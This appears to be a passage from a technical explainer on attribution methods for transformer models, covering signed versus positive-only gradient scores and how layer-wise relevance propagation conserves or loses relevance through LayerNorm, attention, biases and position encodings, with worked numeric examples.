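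Losing negative relevance can matter in practice. Hödl, Kachman and colleagues (2024), in *What can attribution methods show us about chemical language models?*, adapted the positive-only approach to a model that predicts how well a molecule dissolves in water. They separated the model's internal features into those that raised the prediction and those that lowered it, then traced each group back to the input. The features that lowered it received no relevance, although they made up a significant part of the prediction. The attention gradients were already zero for these features, so removing negative products may not be the only cause. The researchers suspect this is one reason the maps did not match the parts of molecules that attract or repel water. SHAP, which hides combinations of inputs and measures the effects, gave sensible signs on a closely related version of the model, with positive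 values for oxygen and nitrogen atoms and negative values for carbon skeletons.

### Why earlier methods kept only positive gradients

Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, asked why so many methods had adopted this step and found little argument for it in the original papers. GAE cites its predecessor, which explains only that the positive values resemble positive relevance. Cui and colleagues suggest that later researchers copied the step from earlier work, and that the alternatives may have looked worse when tried.

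Two alternatives were tested on vision transformers. Using the gradient's absolute value highlighted every object the model recognised, whichever class was being explained. Using the full gradient, with its signs, worked well on pictures of two animals, marking the chosen animal as positive and the other as negative, with less background noise than GAE. On pictures of a single object, the full gradient failed to cover the object.

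They explain that the gradient shows where attention would have to move to change the class's logit fastest. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, that direction runs from one animal to the other. To check this, they adjusted only the attention maps to lower the zebra's logit, and the positive scores gradually moved to the elephant. When there is only one object, the model's other 999 classes all draw on the same region, so their combined pull has no clear direction and can even point to the background. When they placed a picture of another animal beside the object, the gradient had a clear direction and the map covered the whole object.

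Comparing two classes directly can have the same effect. In one case, the model identified a bird as a bald eagle, but ImageNet labelled it "kite". A map contrasting the two classes showed that the model treated the bird's white head as evidence for "kite". Cui and colleagues then found many bald eagles among the training images labelled as kites.

Their numerical comparison with GAE is less persuasive. They took about 5,000 ImageNet pictures and attached a zebra to each one. Removing the highest-scoring patches first gave similar results for both methods. Removing the lowest-scoring first favoured the full gradient, because it gave the zebra negative scores. The zebra was therefore removed early, which helped the model recognise the original object. The added zebra guaranteed a competing class in every picture, which suits their method, and they did not count violations.

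A method that keeps the signs can still get them wrong in a deep model. Suppose position B holds −3 towards a class from its own word and reads +1 from word A in the first layer, for a total of −2. In the second layer, CLS reads B with a weight of 0.5, so the logit is −1. Word A has raised the logit by 0.5. Attention × gradient gives +0.5 for B's reading of A and −1 for CLS's reading of B. Multiplying the layers, as Cui and colleagues do, gives A a score of −0.5, which has the wrong sign. GAE replaces the −1 with zero, so A gets no score. The derivative in the first layer already includes the effects of the second, so multiplying by the second layer's score applies them twice.

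### Evidence from large language models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the violation test on large language models. Some recent studies are similar, but they measure other things.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention and gradient explanations on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept only the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and checked whether these preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. When they deleted the remaining tokens, the top-scoring tokens did worse than most of the random sets in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. For "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", gradients highlighted "a" and "movie", while attention highlighted "gorgeous" and "seductive". Gradients alone can therefore highlight worse words than attention does.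 The study did not test the product of attention and gradients, or whether any score had the right sign.

Another approach is to learn how much weight to give each attention head. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) removed random parts of the input, measured the effects on a model's answer, and fitted one coefficient per head to predict them. Once trained, the method performed about as well as methods that need many removals for each new answer, with a fraction of the computation. A negative coefficient could indicate a head that usually suppresses what it attends to. But the same coefficient applies to everything a head attends to, so it can't give "good" and "horrible" opposite signs when one head attends to both.

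Researchers also continue to discard negative scores. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) used integrated gradients to find which words in a prompt push a model towards deferring to an authority. Across five models and 2.44 million scored tokens, about half the scores were negative. The study kept only the positive ones, partly because the largest negative scores fell on punctuation and words like "the" and "of", and partly because positive and negative scores could cancel and make its measure unstable. These are sensible reasons for a study of what encourages deference, but they don't establish that the negative scores were noise, which the study could have tested by removing those tokens and measuring the effect.

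*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) checked signs more directly by testing its token scores on a known mechanism. It used sentences in which one of two names appears twice and the model should complete the text with the other name. Earlier research had found heads that detect the repeated name and suppress it. The paper's scores for the second mention's effect on the prediction of that same name reflected this suppression. This is good evidence that a signed score can reveal suppression, but it covers only one well-studied behaviour.

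In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give tokens signed scores to explain long answers from language models. They run the model on the original prompt and again with the chosen tokens masked, then divide the difference in the answer's log-probability among those tokens. In each attention layer, they use the average of the two runs' weights and values instead of the derivative at the original input. The token scores therefore add up to the measured change, which ordinary gradients do not guarantee. On Qwen3-8B, the method had the best result of the seven methods compared on 10 of 13 tasks under RISE, a measure based on deleting tokens in order of their scores. Liang and colleagues used only the positive scores for a second deletion measure and for the test of whether the method found the relevant evidence. Their results support the method's choice of important tokens, but largely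 do not test whether the tokens it marks as opposing an answer actually oppose it.

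## Where relevance is lost in a transformer

DeltaTrace's token scores add up to the change that they explain. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes a similar demand at every layer of the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for image classifiers, two years before the transformer appeared. A neuron's relevance is the part of the output score that LRP assigns to it. The output starts with relevance equal to the score $f(x)$, and each layer passes its relevance down to the layer below until it reaches the input. The total must stay the same throughout:

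$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

This requirement is called conservation. Several parts of a transformer violate it unless the method has special rules for them.

### Sharing out a score

Suppose neuron $j$ adds up contributions $c_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ from its inputs, plus a constant $b_j$ called the bias, to get $y_j$. The basic LRP rule shares out the neuron's relevance in proportion to these contributions:

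$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{c_{ij}}{y_j}\, R_j$$

An input that feeds several neurons receives a share of relevance from each. If the input's contribution to a neuron has the opposite sign to the neuron's total, its share has the opposite sign to the neuron's relevance. LRP scores can therefore show whether an input counts for or against the output, which attention weights cannot.

In the original three-token review, the contributions of "good", "horrible" and "service" are +0.6, −0.9 and 0, and the score is their sum, −0.3. With the attention weights held fixed, the rule multiplies this score by −2, 3 and 0, which gives the same three contributions.

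The trouble starts when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. Take a neuron deeper in the network with relevance 1 and contributions of +0.6 and −0.599. Its total is 0.001, so the two inputs receive relevance of 600 and −599. To prevent this, Bach and colleagues add a small constant ε, the stabiliser, which moves the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{c_{ij}}{y_j + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(y_j)}\, R_j$$

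With ε = 0.1, those two inputs receive about 5.94 and −5.93. These scores are much smaller, but they add up to only 0.01, so the stabiliser absorbs 99% of the relevance. The effect on the three-token review is milder. The denominator changes from −0.3 to −0.4, so "good" gets +0.45 and "horrible" gets −0.675. These add up to −0.225, so the stabiliser absorbs 0.075 of the 0.3.

### Gradient × input as an LRP rule

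Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used LRP to find out where gradient × input goes wrong. If the relevance of every neuron is its value times its derivative, the chain rule gives the share that neuron $j$ passes to input $i$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i\,(\partial y_j / \partial x_i)}{y_j}\, R_j$$

In a linear layer the derivative is the weight $w_{ij}$, so this is the proportional rule again. Gradient × input is therefore a form of LRP, and we can check each layer separately for conservation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that LRP rules for transformers can be implemented as gradient × input by changing only the non-linear layers.

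Under gradient × input, a layer conserves total relevance if doubling all its inputs always doubles its output. This is because the products of inputs and derivatives add up to the rate at which the output changes when all the inputs grow by the same proportion.

| Step | Output when its inputs double | Total relevance passed down |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map without bias, addition or ReLU | Doubles | Unchanged |
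| Product of two inputs | Quadruples | Doubles |
| LayerNorm | Hardly changes | Almost zero |
| Linear map with a bias | Does not exactly double | Differs by the bias's share |

ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, passes the test, but GELU, a smooth alternative used in many transformers, does not. For an input of 1, GELU outputs about 0.84, and gradient × input passes down 1.29 times the relevance it receives.

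### LayerNorm

When LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, it first adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. This constant is also written ε but has nothing to do with LRP's stabiliser. Leaving aside the learned scale and offset, Ali and colleagues prove that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}\sum_i R(y_i)$$

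With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about 0.001% of the total relevance remains after layer normalization. Subtracting the mean conserves relevance, so the whole loss comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If all the entries double, their standard deviation doubles too, so the result barely changes.

Individual scores can be nonzero even when they add up to zero. For the vector (3, 2, 1), ignoring ε and using the first normalised entry (1.22) as the output, gradient × input gives scores of +0.61, −0.82 and +0.20, which add up to zero. If the standard deviation were a fixed number, the scores would be +2.45, −0.82 and −0.41, and would add up to 1.22. The third score differs in sign because raising the third entry would bring the three values closer together, and the smaller standard deviation would push the first normalised entry up. Dividing by a standard deviation that depends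 on the input can therefore change the sign of a score as well as the total.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) studied vision transformers that merge neighbouring patches as they go deeper. Existing LRP methods have no rules for some of these layers, and a user who applies them anyway has to use ordinary gradients there. In five such models, the total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over. This failure is easy to miss. The maps still located the objects well, since a map that adds up to zero still has a highest point. The program also raised no error, so *HiLRP* adds a check that stops it if any normalisation layer runs without its special rule.

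How much relevance a residual connection preserves depends on where LayerNorm is placed. In the original transformer, LayerNorm comes after the residual addition, so all the relevance passes through it. Many later models normalise only the input to the attention or feed-forward part, and the residual connection carries an unnormalised copy around both the LayerNorm and that part. Suppose the addition receives relevance of 1 and assigns 0.7 to the copy and 0.3 to the other branch. LayerNorm removes almost all of the 0.3, but the 0.7 survives. If the same split occurred at ten additions in a row, less than 3% of the relevance would remain.

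This protection is incomplete, because many of these models apply one more LayerNorm just before the final readout. No path bypasses it, so the total relevance is close to zero before it reaches the last attention layer. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel.

### Attention and matrix products

An attention head uses its inputs twice, once for the value vectors and once for the attention weights. Ali and colleagues derive the effect on gradient × input. With $x_j$ for the tokens that the head reads from, $x'_i$ for the tokens that do the reading and $y_i$ for the head's outputs, their equation is

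$$\sum_j R(x_j) + \sum_i R(x'_i) = \sum_i R(y_i) + 2\sum_i \operatorname{Cov}_i(s_i, x)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}$$

They leave out the value matrix, which they treat as a separate linear layer. In self-attention, each token both attends and is attended to, so it collects relevance in both roles.

The last term is the covariance, across the tokens of one input, between the attention scores before the softmax and the content of the tokens, with the attention weights as probabilities. It is unrelated to covariate shift. The term is usually not zero, because the model computes the attention scores from the same vectors that supply the content. Ali and colleagues state the equation for centred inputs, but the extra terms in their proof are covariances even without that assumption.

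The term arises because gradient × input gives the full relevance of a product to each factor. For example, in 3 × 2 = 6, each number gets a score of 6, for a total of 12. In the three-token review, the head's output has relevance −0.3 and is the product of attention weights and values, so the weights and the values each get −0.3 in total. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* states in a lemma that the propagation rule conserves relevance for the sum of two activation maps but generally not for their matrix product.

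1. The product of weights and values gives −0.3 to the values and another −0.3 to the attention weights.
2. Passing the weights' share back through the softmax changes its total from −0.3 to the covariance, which is −0.53 here.
3. Each attention score is itself the product of a query and a key, so the keys receive −0.53 and the query receives −0.53.

The total is now about −1.36, more than four times the score. Relevance can therefore be created as well as lost. If the readout value of "good" is +4 instead of +2, the model's score is +0.3, but the total is about −1.13. Someone who added up the map would conclude that the evidence was against "positive", the label the model chose.

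Ali and colleagues found that conservation also fails in trained models, not only in small constructed examples. They compared the output score with the sum of the explanation scores on a film-review model and on a two-layer graph transformer that recognises handwritten digits. For the digits, the gradient × input sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. When they treated the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants, the sums followed the outputs closely on both models. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of attention from that of LayerNorm.

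Generic Attention Explainability, rollout and attention flow also failed to conserve relevance on the film reviews. This is expected for rollout, because its weights for each position add up to one whatever the model's output.

Inflation varies from head to head because the covariance does. As Ali and colleagues point out, some heads can therefore have too much influence on the explanation and others too little. Rescaling the whole map would correct the inflation only if every head inflated its relevance by the same factor.

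### Residual additions

Addition conserves relevance, but it can still produce unusable scores. Suppose a residual connection adds 1,001 and −1,000 to get 1, and the result has relevance 1. The proportional rule then gives 1,001 to one branch and −1,000 to the other. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* proves this with a similar example in which the two scores grow without limit while their sum stays fixed. The branches can cancel like this because transformer activations are often negative.

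Such scores make any later loss of relevance more serious. If the next step down absorbs just 0.1% of the first branch's relevance, the total falls from 1 to about zero. A stabiliser would limit the scores, but it would also absorb relevance, as in the earlier example of 0.6 and −0.599. The paper instead rescales the two totals after each addition or matrix product.

### Biases and position encodings

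A bias affects the output but belongs to no token. Bach and colleagues show that under the proportional rule, the inputs of neuron $j$ together receive

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j}{y_j}\right)$$

Suppose the review classifier's readout has a bias of +0.5, which raises the review's score from −0.3 to +0.2. The classifier now labels the review positive, but the tokens' scores still add up to −0.3. The map correctly shows what the words contributed, but it doesn't fully explain the prediction, because the bias decided the label. Ali and colleagues suspect that biases explain the small gaps that remained between the output and the total relevance after their corrections.

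One remedy is to divide the bias among the inputs. In *What is relevant in a text document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) divided both the bias and the stabiliser this way when they explained how a convolutional network sorted newsgroup posts by topic. In the review example, each token would receive an extra 0.17, so the total would match the score of +0.2. But "service" would appear to support the label even though it contributed nothing.

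Position encodings, such as the vectors that the original transformer adds to its token embeddings, raise a similar problem. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that some of the relevance of the summed embedding belongs to the position, so a map that reports only the token's part breaks conservation. If the map instead assigns all of this relevance to the token, the total is right, but the token also gets credit for its position.

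In DeiT, a family of vision transformers, position received 16.75% of the relevance in the smallest of the three models, 22.39% in the middle one and 9.22% in the largest. The method used to measure this keeps only positive contributions when it combines the scores, so these figures may not be exact shares of the model's signed output. They are still large enough to matter for a map meant to divide up the whole prediction.

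Many newer language models apply positional information inside each attention layer instead. For these, Bakish and colleagues construct a two-token model whose query, key and value weights are all zero, so attention depends only on position and the output comes from a bias in the value vectors. Existing LRP rules give both tokens a score of zero, which the researchers consider unfaithful.

Leaving out the softmax makes the example less convincing. With a softmax, the attention weights would add up to one, and since both value vectors equal the bias, the output would be the same whatever the weights were. The example therefore shows that relevance is lost through the bias more clearly than it shows a loss through position. Zero is also a defensible score for the two tokens, since replacing either with another word would not change the output.

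### Lost and misplaced relevance

Losing relevance and dividing it wrongly among the tokens are different faults, and fixing the first can cause the second. The table applies four rules to the original three-token review, again with fixed attention weights and no bias.

| Rule | "good" | "horrible" | "service" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | +0.6 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.3 |
| ε-rule with ε = 0.1 | +0.45 | −0.675 | 0 | −0.225 |
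| ε-rule, absorbed part spread over the tokens | +0.425 | −0.7 | −0.025 | −0.3 |
| Shares by absolute size | −0.12 | −0.18 | 0 | −0.3 |

The ε-rule loses a quarter of the relevance, but it shrinks every score by the same factor, so the order, signs and proportions are still right. The third rule, which Arras and colleagues used, restores the total by giving "service" a score that doesn't reflect its contribution. The last rule comes from a counterexample by Bach and colleagues, who warned from the start that conservation does not guarantee a meaningful explanation. It conserves the total exactly but marks "good" as evidence for a negative review.

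In a deep network, the ε-rule loses relevance unevenly. A neuron whose inputs nearly cancel loses most of its relevance, while one with a large total loses very little. A word that acts mainly through neurons of the first kind will therefore look less important than it was. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) also points out that the linear assumption behind proportional sharing does not hold for softmax and the products in attention. A rule can conserve relevance in these steps and still divide it in a way that doesn't match what the model computed.

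Relevance can also leave a layer without being lost. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) applies LRP to a transformer with an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. At each decoder layer, some relevance "leaks" to the encoder, so the decoder's total falls. The paper traces this relevance through the encoder to the source words, and the scores of the source words and the words already written in the translation still add up to the prediction.

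This lets them measure how much of each prediction comes from the source sentence and how much from the translation so far. But they use a version of LRP that keeps only positive contributions, because heatmaps that included negative ones looked unreasonable. Their scores conserve total relevance but cannot show whether a source word made the chosen translation less likely.

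## Propagation rules for attention, normalisation and position

Each set of LRP rules for transformers computes the relevance of a layer's inputs from the relevance of its output. The sets differ mainly in which parts of the forward computation they treat as constant during the backward pass.

### Early rules for the softmax

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to measure how much each attention head matters to a transformer's output. Its backward pass stops at the encoder layer whose heads it scores, so the words receive no relevance. Voita, Sennrich and Titov later propagated relevance back to the words, as described in the previous section.

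To pass relevance from the attention weights to the queries and keys, a method needs a rule for the softmax. Voita, Sennrich and Titov based theirs on a Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight-line approximation. With $s_i$ for the attention scores before the softmax and $p_j$ for the resulting weights, each weight splits into a part that the scores account for and a constant remainder:

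$$p_j = \sum_i \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_i}\, s_i + \tilde b_j$$

In the three-token review, scores of about 1.1, 1.8 and 0 give weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. For "horrible", the sum is 0.23, so the remaining 0.37 of its 0.6 weight isn't attributable to any score. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) explains that Voita, Sennrich and Titov divided the relevance of this remainder evenly among the scores to keep total relevance constant.

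This can make the next step unstable. "Service" has a score of exactly 0 but would still receive part of the remainder, say 0.05. Its score is the sum of products of query and key entries, which might be +0.4 and −0.4. The ε-rule divides by that sum, which is zero, plus a tiny stabiliser. With ε = 0.000001, the two products receive relevance of 20,000 and −20,000. An older rule, which passes each weight's relevance unchanged to its score, has the same weakness. Achtibat and colleagues also found that the early variants did not conserve relevance in matrix products.

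Chefer, Gur and Wolf used relevance differently in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run LRP backward through the network. After every addition or matrix product of two activations, rescale the relevance of the two inputs so that their totals add up to the relevance that came in.
2. In each layer, multiply the relevance $R^A$ of every attention weight by the derivative of the class's logit with respect to that weight. Replace negative products with zero, average over heads and add the identity matrix for the residual connection.
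3. Multiply the resulting matrices across layers, as in attention rollout.

The second step computes

$$\bar A = I + \text{mean over heads of } (\nabla A \odot R^A)^+$$

The rescaling reduces the extreme scores that residual additions produce. In the example from the previous section, it gives each branch about 0.5 instead of 1,001 and −1,000. But the second branch's total is now positive, even though that branch counteracted the result.

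The second step can also hide evidence against the predicted label. Achtibat and colleagues observe that the product of relevance and gradient approximates a squared relevance, because the gradient already contains most of the information in $R^A$. In the altered review, where "good" has a readout value of +4 and the model predicts "positive", the attention weight of "horrible" has a relevance of −0.45 and a gradient of −1.5. Their product is +0.68, so "horrible" appears as evidence for the positive label. Chefer, Gur and Wolf later replaced the relevance in this product with the attention weight itself, which gave Generic Attention Explainability.

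### CP-LRP: holding the weights and the divisor constant

Ali and colleagues avoided the softmax altogether. Their method, which later papers call CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), treats the attention weights as if they were fixed weights of a linear layer. Relevance enters at a head's outputs $z_i$ and leaves at the value vectors, in proportion to what each position contributed:

$$R(v_j) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_m a_{im}\, v_m}\, R(z_i)$$

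The division applies to each vector entry separately. Ali and colleagues point out that earlier work treated LSTM gates, which control how much information passes through, in the same way.

LayerNorm gets similar treatment. The rule holds the divisor constant, so only the subtraction of the mean remains, and that is linear. For a vector with $N$ entries, with $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, the rule is

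$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{N})}{\sum_m x_m\,(\delta_{mj} - \tfrac{1}{N})}\, R(y_j)$$

The divisor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For the vector (3, 2, 1), this gives the fixed-divisor scores from the previous section, +2.45, −0.82 and −0.41.

Nobody has to program either formula. Gradient × input already applies the proportional rule to linear layers, so it is enough to stop the gradient from passing through the attention weights and the divisor. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, the command `detach()` does this. It keeps a value but discards the record of how the program computed it. The whole method is then:

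1. Add `detach()` to the attention weights in every head and to the divisor in every LayerNorm. The model's output stays the same.
2. Run the model and compute the derivative of the chosen logit with respect to the input embeddings.
3. Multiply each embedding by its derivative and add up the products for each token.

This takes no longer than ordinary gradient × input, and usually less time, because the program has fewer derivatives to compute.

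In the three-token review, with the attention weights detached, the derivative of the score with respect to a value vector is the attention weight times the readout vector. Multiplying this by the value vector gives the exact contributions of +0.6 for "good", −0.9 for "horrible" and 0 for "service". If the weights were not detached, gradient × input could give "good" the wrong sign.

According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations, including that of Ali and colleagues, used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the activation function of the feed-forward network. A GELU in that network can therefore still inflate or shrink the relevance, as the previous section showed.

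CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant, so queries and keys receive no relevance. Suppose a model classifies whether the reviewer in "Service? Good food, horrible service" liked the thing named in the first word. The query from the first word makes the head attend to "horrible". If the first word's own value vector adds nothing to the score, CP-LRP assigns the head's whole output to "horrible" and gives the first word zero, even though changing that word to "Food" would make the head attend to "good" and reverse the answer. The first word may receive relevance through other heads or the residual connection, but it gets none for determining where this head attends.

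CP-LRP therefore explains what each position contributed to the output, with the attention weights held fixed. For many sentiment reviews, this may explain most of the prediction. It is poorly suited to tasks in which one word determines which other word matters, such as answering a question about a passage.

### AttnLRP: sending relevance to queries and keys

Achtibat and colleagues wanted explanations to account for which tokens an attention head attends to, so AttnLRP propagates relevance through all three steps of the head.

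1. **Weights times values.** Each product $a_{ij} v_j$ has two factors, and each factor gets half of the product's relevance.
2. **Softmax.** The relevance of the weights moves to the attention scores by a Taylor expansion at the actual input.
3. **Queries times keys.** Each attention score is a sum of products of query and key entries, and each factor again gets half.

The first step combines the proportional rule for the sum with the equal split for each product. For one entry $v_{jp}$ of a value vector and the matching entry $z_{ip}$ of the output, it gives

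$$R(a_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{ij}\, v_{jp}}{2 z_{ip} + \varepsilon}\, R(z_{ip}), \qquad R(v_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}\, v_{jp}}{2 z_{ip} + \varepsilon}\, R(z_{ip})$$

The stabiliser has the same sign as the output entry. Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. If both numbers in 3 × 2 = 6 start at zero and are restored one at a time, restoring the second raises the product from 0 to 6. Averaged over the two possible orders, each number is assigned 3, half the 6 it gets from gradient × input.

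For the softmax, the rule is

$$R(s_i) = s_i\Big(R(p_i) - p_i \sum_j R(p_j)\Big)$$

The remainder $\tilde b_j$ from the Taylor expansion keeps its own relevance instead of passing it to any token. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is right for a softmax because it gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$ even when every attention score is zero. That default behaves like a bias, so they count its relevance as preserved, as they do for other biases. This rule also avoids the instability of the early rules, since an attention score of zero receives zero relevance.

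The table follows the score of −0.3 through the three-token review. CLS appears because it supplies the query.

| Route | "good" | "horrible" | "service" | CLS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | +0.300 | −0.450 | 0 | 0 | −0.150 |
| Keys | +0.190 | −0.323 | 0 | 0 | −0.133 |
| Query | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.133 | −0.133 |
| All routes | +0.490 | −0.773 | 0 | −0.133 | −0.416 |

The tokens' relevance values sum to −0.416, although the score is −0.3. The softmax's remainder accounts for the other +0.116. Conservation holds only if the total includes this remainder, which the heatmap does not show.

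#### A constant that the softmax ignores

Adding a constant $c$ to every attention score leaves the model's output unchanged. But the rule multiplies by $s_i$ itself, so the relevance of each score changes by

$$c\,\Big(R(p_i) - p_i \sum_j R(p_j)\Big)$$

Because the weights $p_i$ add up to one, these changes add up to zero. The total therefore stays the same while the individual scores move. Subtracting 2.1 from every attention score in the review has this effect:

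| Attention scores | Relevance for "good" | Relevance for "horrible" | Relevance for "service" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.8, 0 | +0.38 | −0.65 | 0 | −0.27 |
| −1.0, −0.3, −2.1 | −0.35 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.27 |

The relevance of the scores for "good" and "horrible" changes sign, although both versions of the model compute the same function.

Whether the change reaches the words depends on where the constant comes from. Many models add a bias to their keys, which raises all the attention scores of a given query by the same amount. In that case the later steps undo the change, because the proportional rule assigns the extra relevance in the keys to the bias and the changes in the query cancel. The words keep their scores of +0.490 and −0.773.

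If the constant comes instead from a component that all the token vectors share, no bias absorbs the extra relevance. When that component affects the keys but not the values, the final scores would be about +0.13 for "good", −0.39 for "horrible" and −0.02 for "service". The first two keep their signs only because the value vectors contribute +0.30 and −0.45. CP-LRP gives +0.6, −0.9 and 0 in every version because it passes no relevance through the attention scores.

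#### Products of more than two factors

The equal split raises a similar problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* illustrates it with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A program that multiplies 2 by 3 first gives half of the relevance, 12, to the 4 and 6 each to the 2 and the 3. A program that multiplies 3 by 4 first gives 12 to the 2.

| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
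|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last row follows from the general form of Achtibat and colleagues' rule, which gives each of $N$ factors $1/N$ of the relevance. The output is 24 in all three cases, and setting any one number to zero would make the output zero.

Linear attention is a variant that drops the softmax, so it can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. Standard attention has to compute the softmax before multiplying by the values, so this ambiguity doesn't arise. The paper suggests that other operations in standard attention may have similar problems.

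#### Normalisation and feed-forward layers

AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through the division in LayerNorm, which is equivalent to treating the divisor as a constant, as CP-LRP does. Ali and colleagues introduced this treatment as a practical fix, and Achtibat and colleagues later derived it from a Taylor expansion around zero instead of around the actual input. They apply the same rule to RMSNorm, which many recent language models use. RMSNorm is simpler than LayerNorm because it divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

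Activation functions such as GELU also pass their relevance down unchanged, because each has only one input to receive it. For linear layers, AttnLRP uses the ε-rule from the previous section, except in vision transformers, where the results were noisy. There Achtibat and colleagues switched to the γ-rule, which enlarges positive weights before sharing out the relevance:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_m x_m\,(w_{mj} + \gamma w_{mj}^+)}\, R_j$$

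Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the neuron with contributions of +0.6 and −0.599, if both inputs are positive, setting γ = 1 doubles the first contribution to 1.2 and raises the denominator to 0.601. The inputs then receive about +2 and −1 instead of 600 and −599. The relevance still adds up to 1, but the scores now favour supporting evidence by design. Achtibat and colleagues list the choice of γ as an open problem because accurate heatmaps for vision transformers depend on it.

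#### Relevance inside the network

AttnLRP assigns relevance to every neuron as it works back from the output, so it can also identify neurons that matter to a prediction. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on Phi-1.5, a small language model, which completed a sentence about where the ice bear lives with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons, in layer 17, responds to text about cold. They switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron, found using a sentence about children and sugar. The model then placed ice bears in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

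This is good evidence that the neurons influence the topics their names suggest. It is weaker evidence that their relevance scores are the right size, because strongly amplifying a neuron can change an output even if the neuron contributed little to the original output.

LRP takes about as much computation as training on one example. It needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and a second forward pass if the program saves memory by recomputing activations instead of storing them. With recomputation, memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. Leave-one-out needs much less memory but an extra forward pass for every token.

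### Relevance for positions

None of these rules assigns relevance to a token's position. Bakish and colleagues added rules for this to AttnLRP and called the resulting method PA-LRP. It treats the input as a list of token-position pairs, and both the token and its position can receive relevance. How PA-LRP divides the relevance depends on how the model encodes position.

#### Positions added to the embedding

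Where a model adds a position vector $P_i$ to each token embedding $E_i$, PA-LRP applies the ε-rule to the sum, entry by entry:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R(P_i + E_i)$$

PA-LRP splits the relevance of each summed entry between the token embedding and the position vector in proportion to their values. If an entry is 0.8 in the embedding and 0.2 in the position vector, and their sum has relevance 1, the token gets 0.8 and the position gets 0.2. The same formula works for learned position vectors and for the sine and cosine waves of the original transformer, because PA-LRP treats the wave values as a precomputed table and doesn't propagate relevance through the sine and cosine functions.

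These shares, however, depend on an arbitrary split of the sum. Subtracting 0.3 from this entry in every token embedding and adding 0.3 to it in every position vector leaves all the sums, and therefore the model's output, unchanged, but the token and the position now get 0.5 each. The share of relevance that position received in DeiT therefore partly reflects how training happened to divide the sum. The combined score of a token and its position does not depend on this split.

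#### Rotary encodings

Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which turns pairs of entries in each query and key by angles proportional to the position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. PA-LRP treats each turn as the product of a rotation matrix and a vector, and applies AttnLRP's equal split. With $\tilde q_i$ and $\tilde k_i$ for the rotated query and key, the position's relevance in one layer is

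$$R(P_i) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde k_i)$$

The other half stays with the contents of the query and key. In the three-token review, about −0.27 would reach the rotated queries and keys, and −0.13 of it would go to positions.

The rule divides relevance equally between the vector and its positional rotation, whatever the angle. Even a rotation by zero degrees, which leaves the vector unchanged, receives half. The result identifies tokens whose queries and keys mattered to the output, but it does not measure how much the output would change if those tokens were elsewhere in the text.

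#### Distance terms

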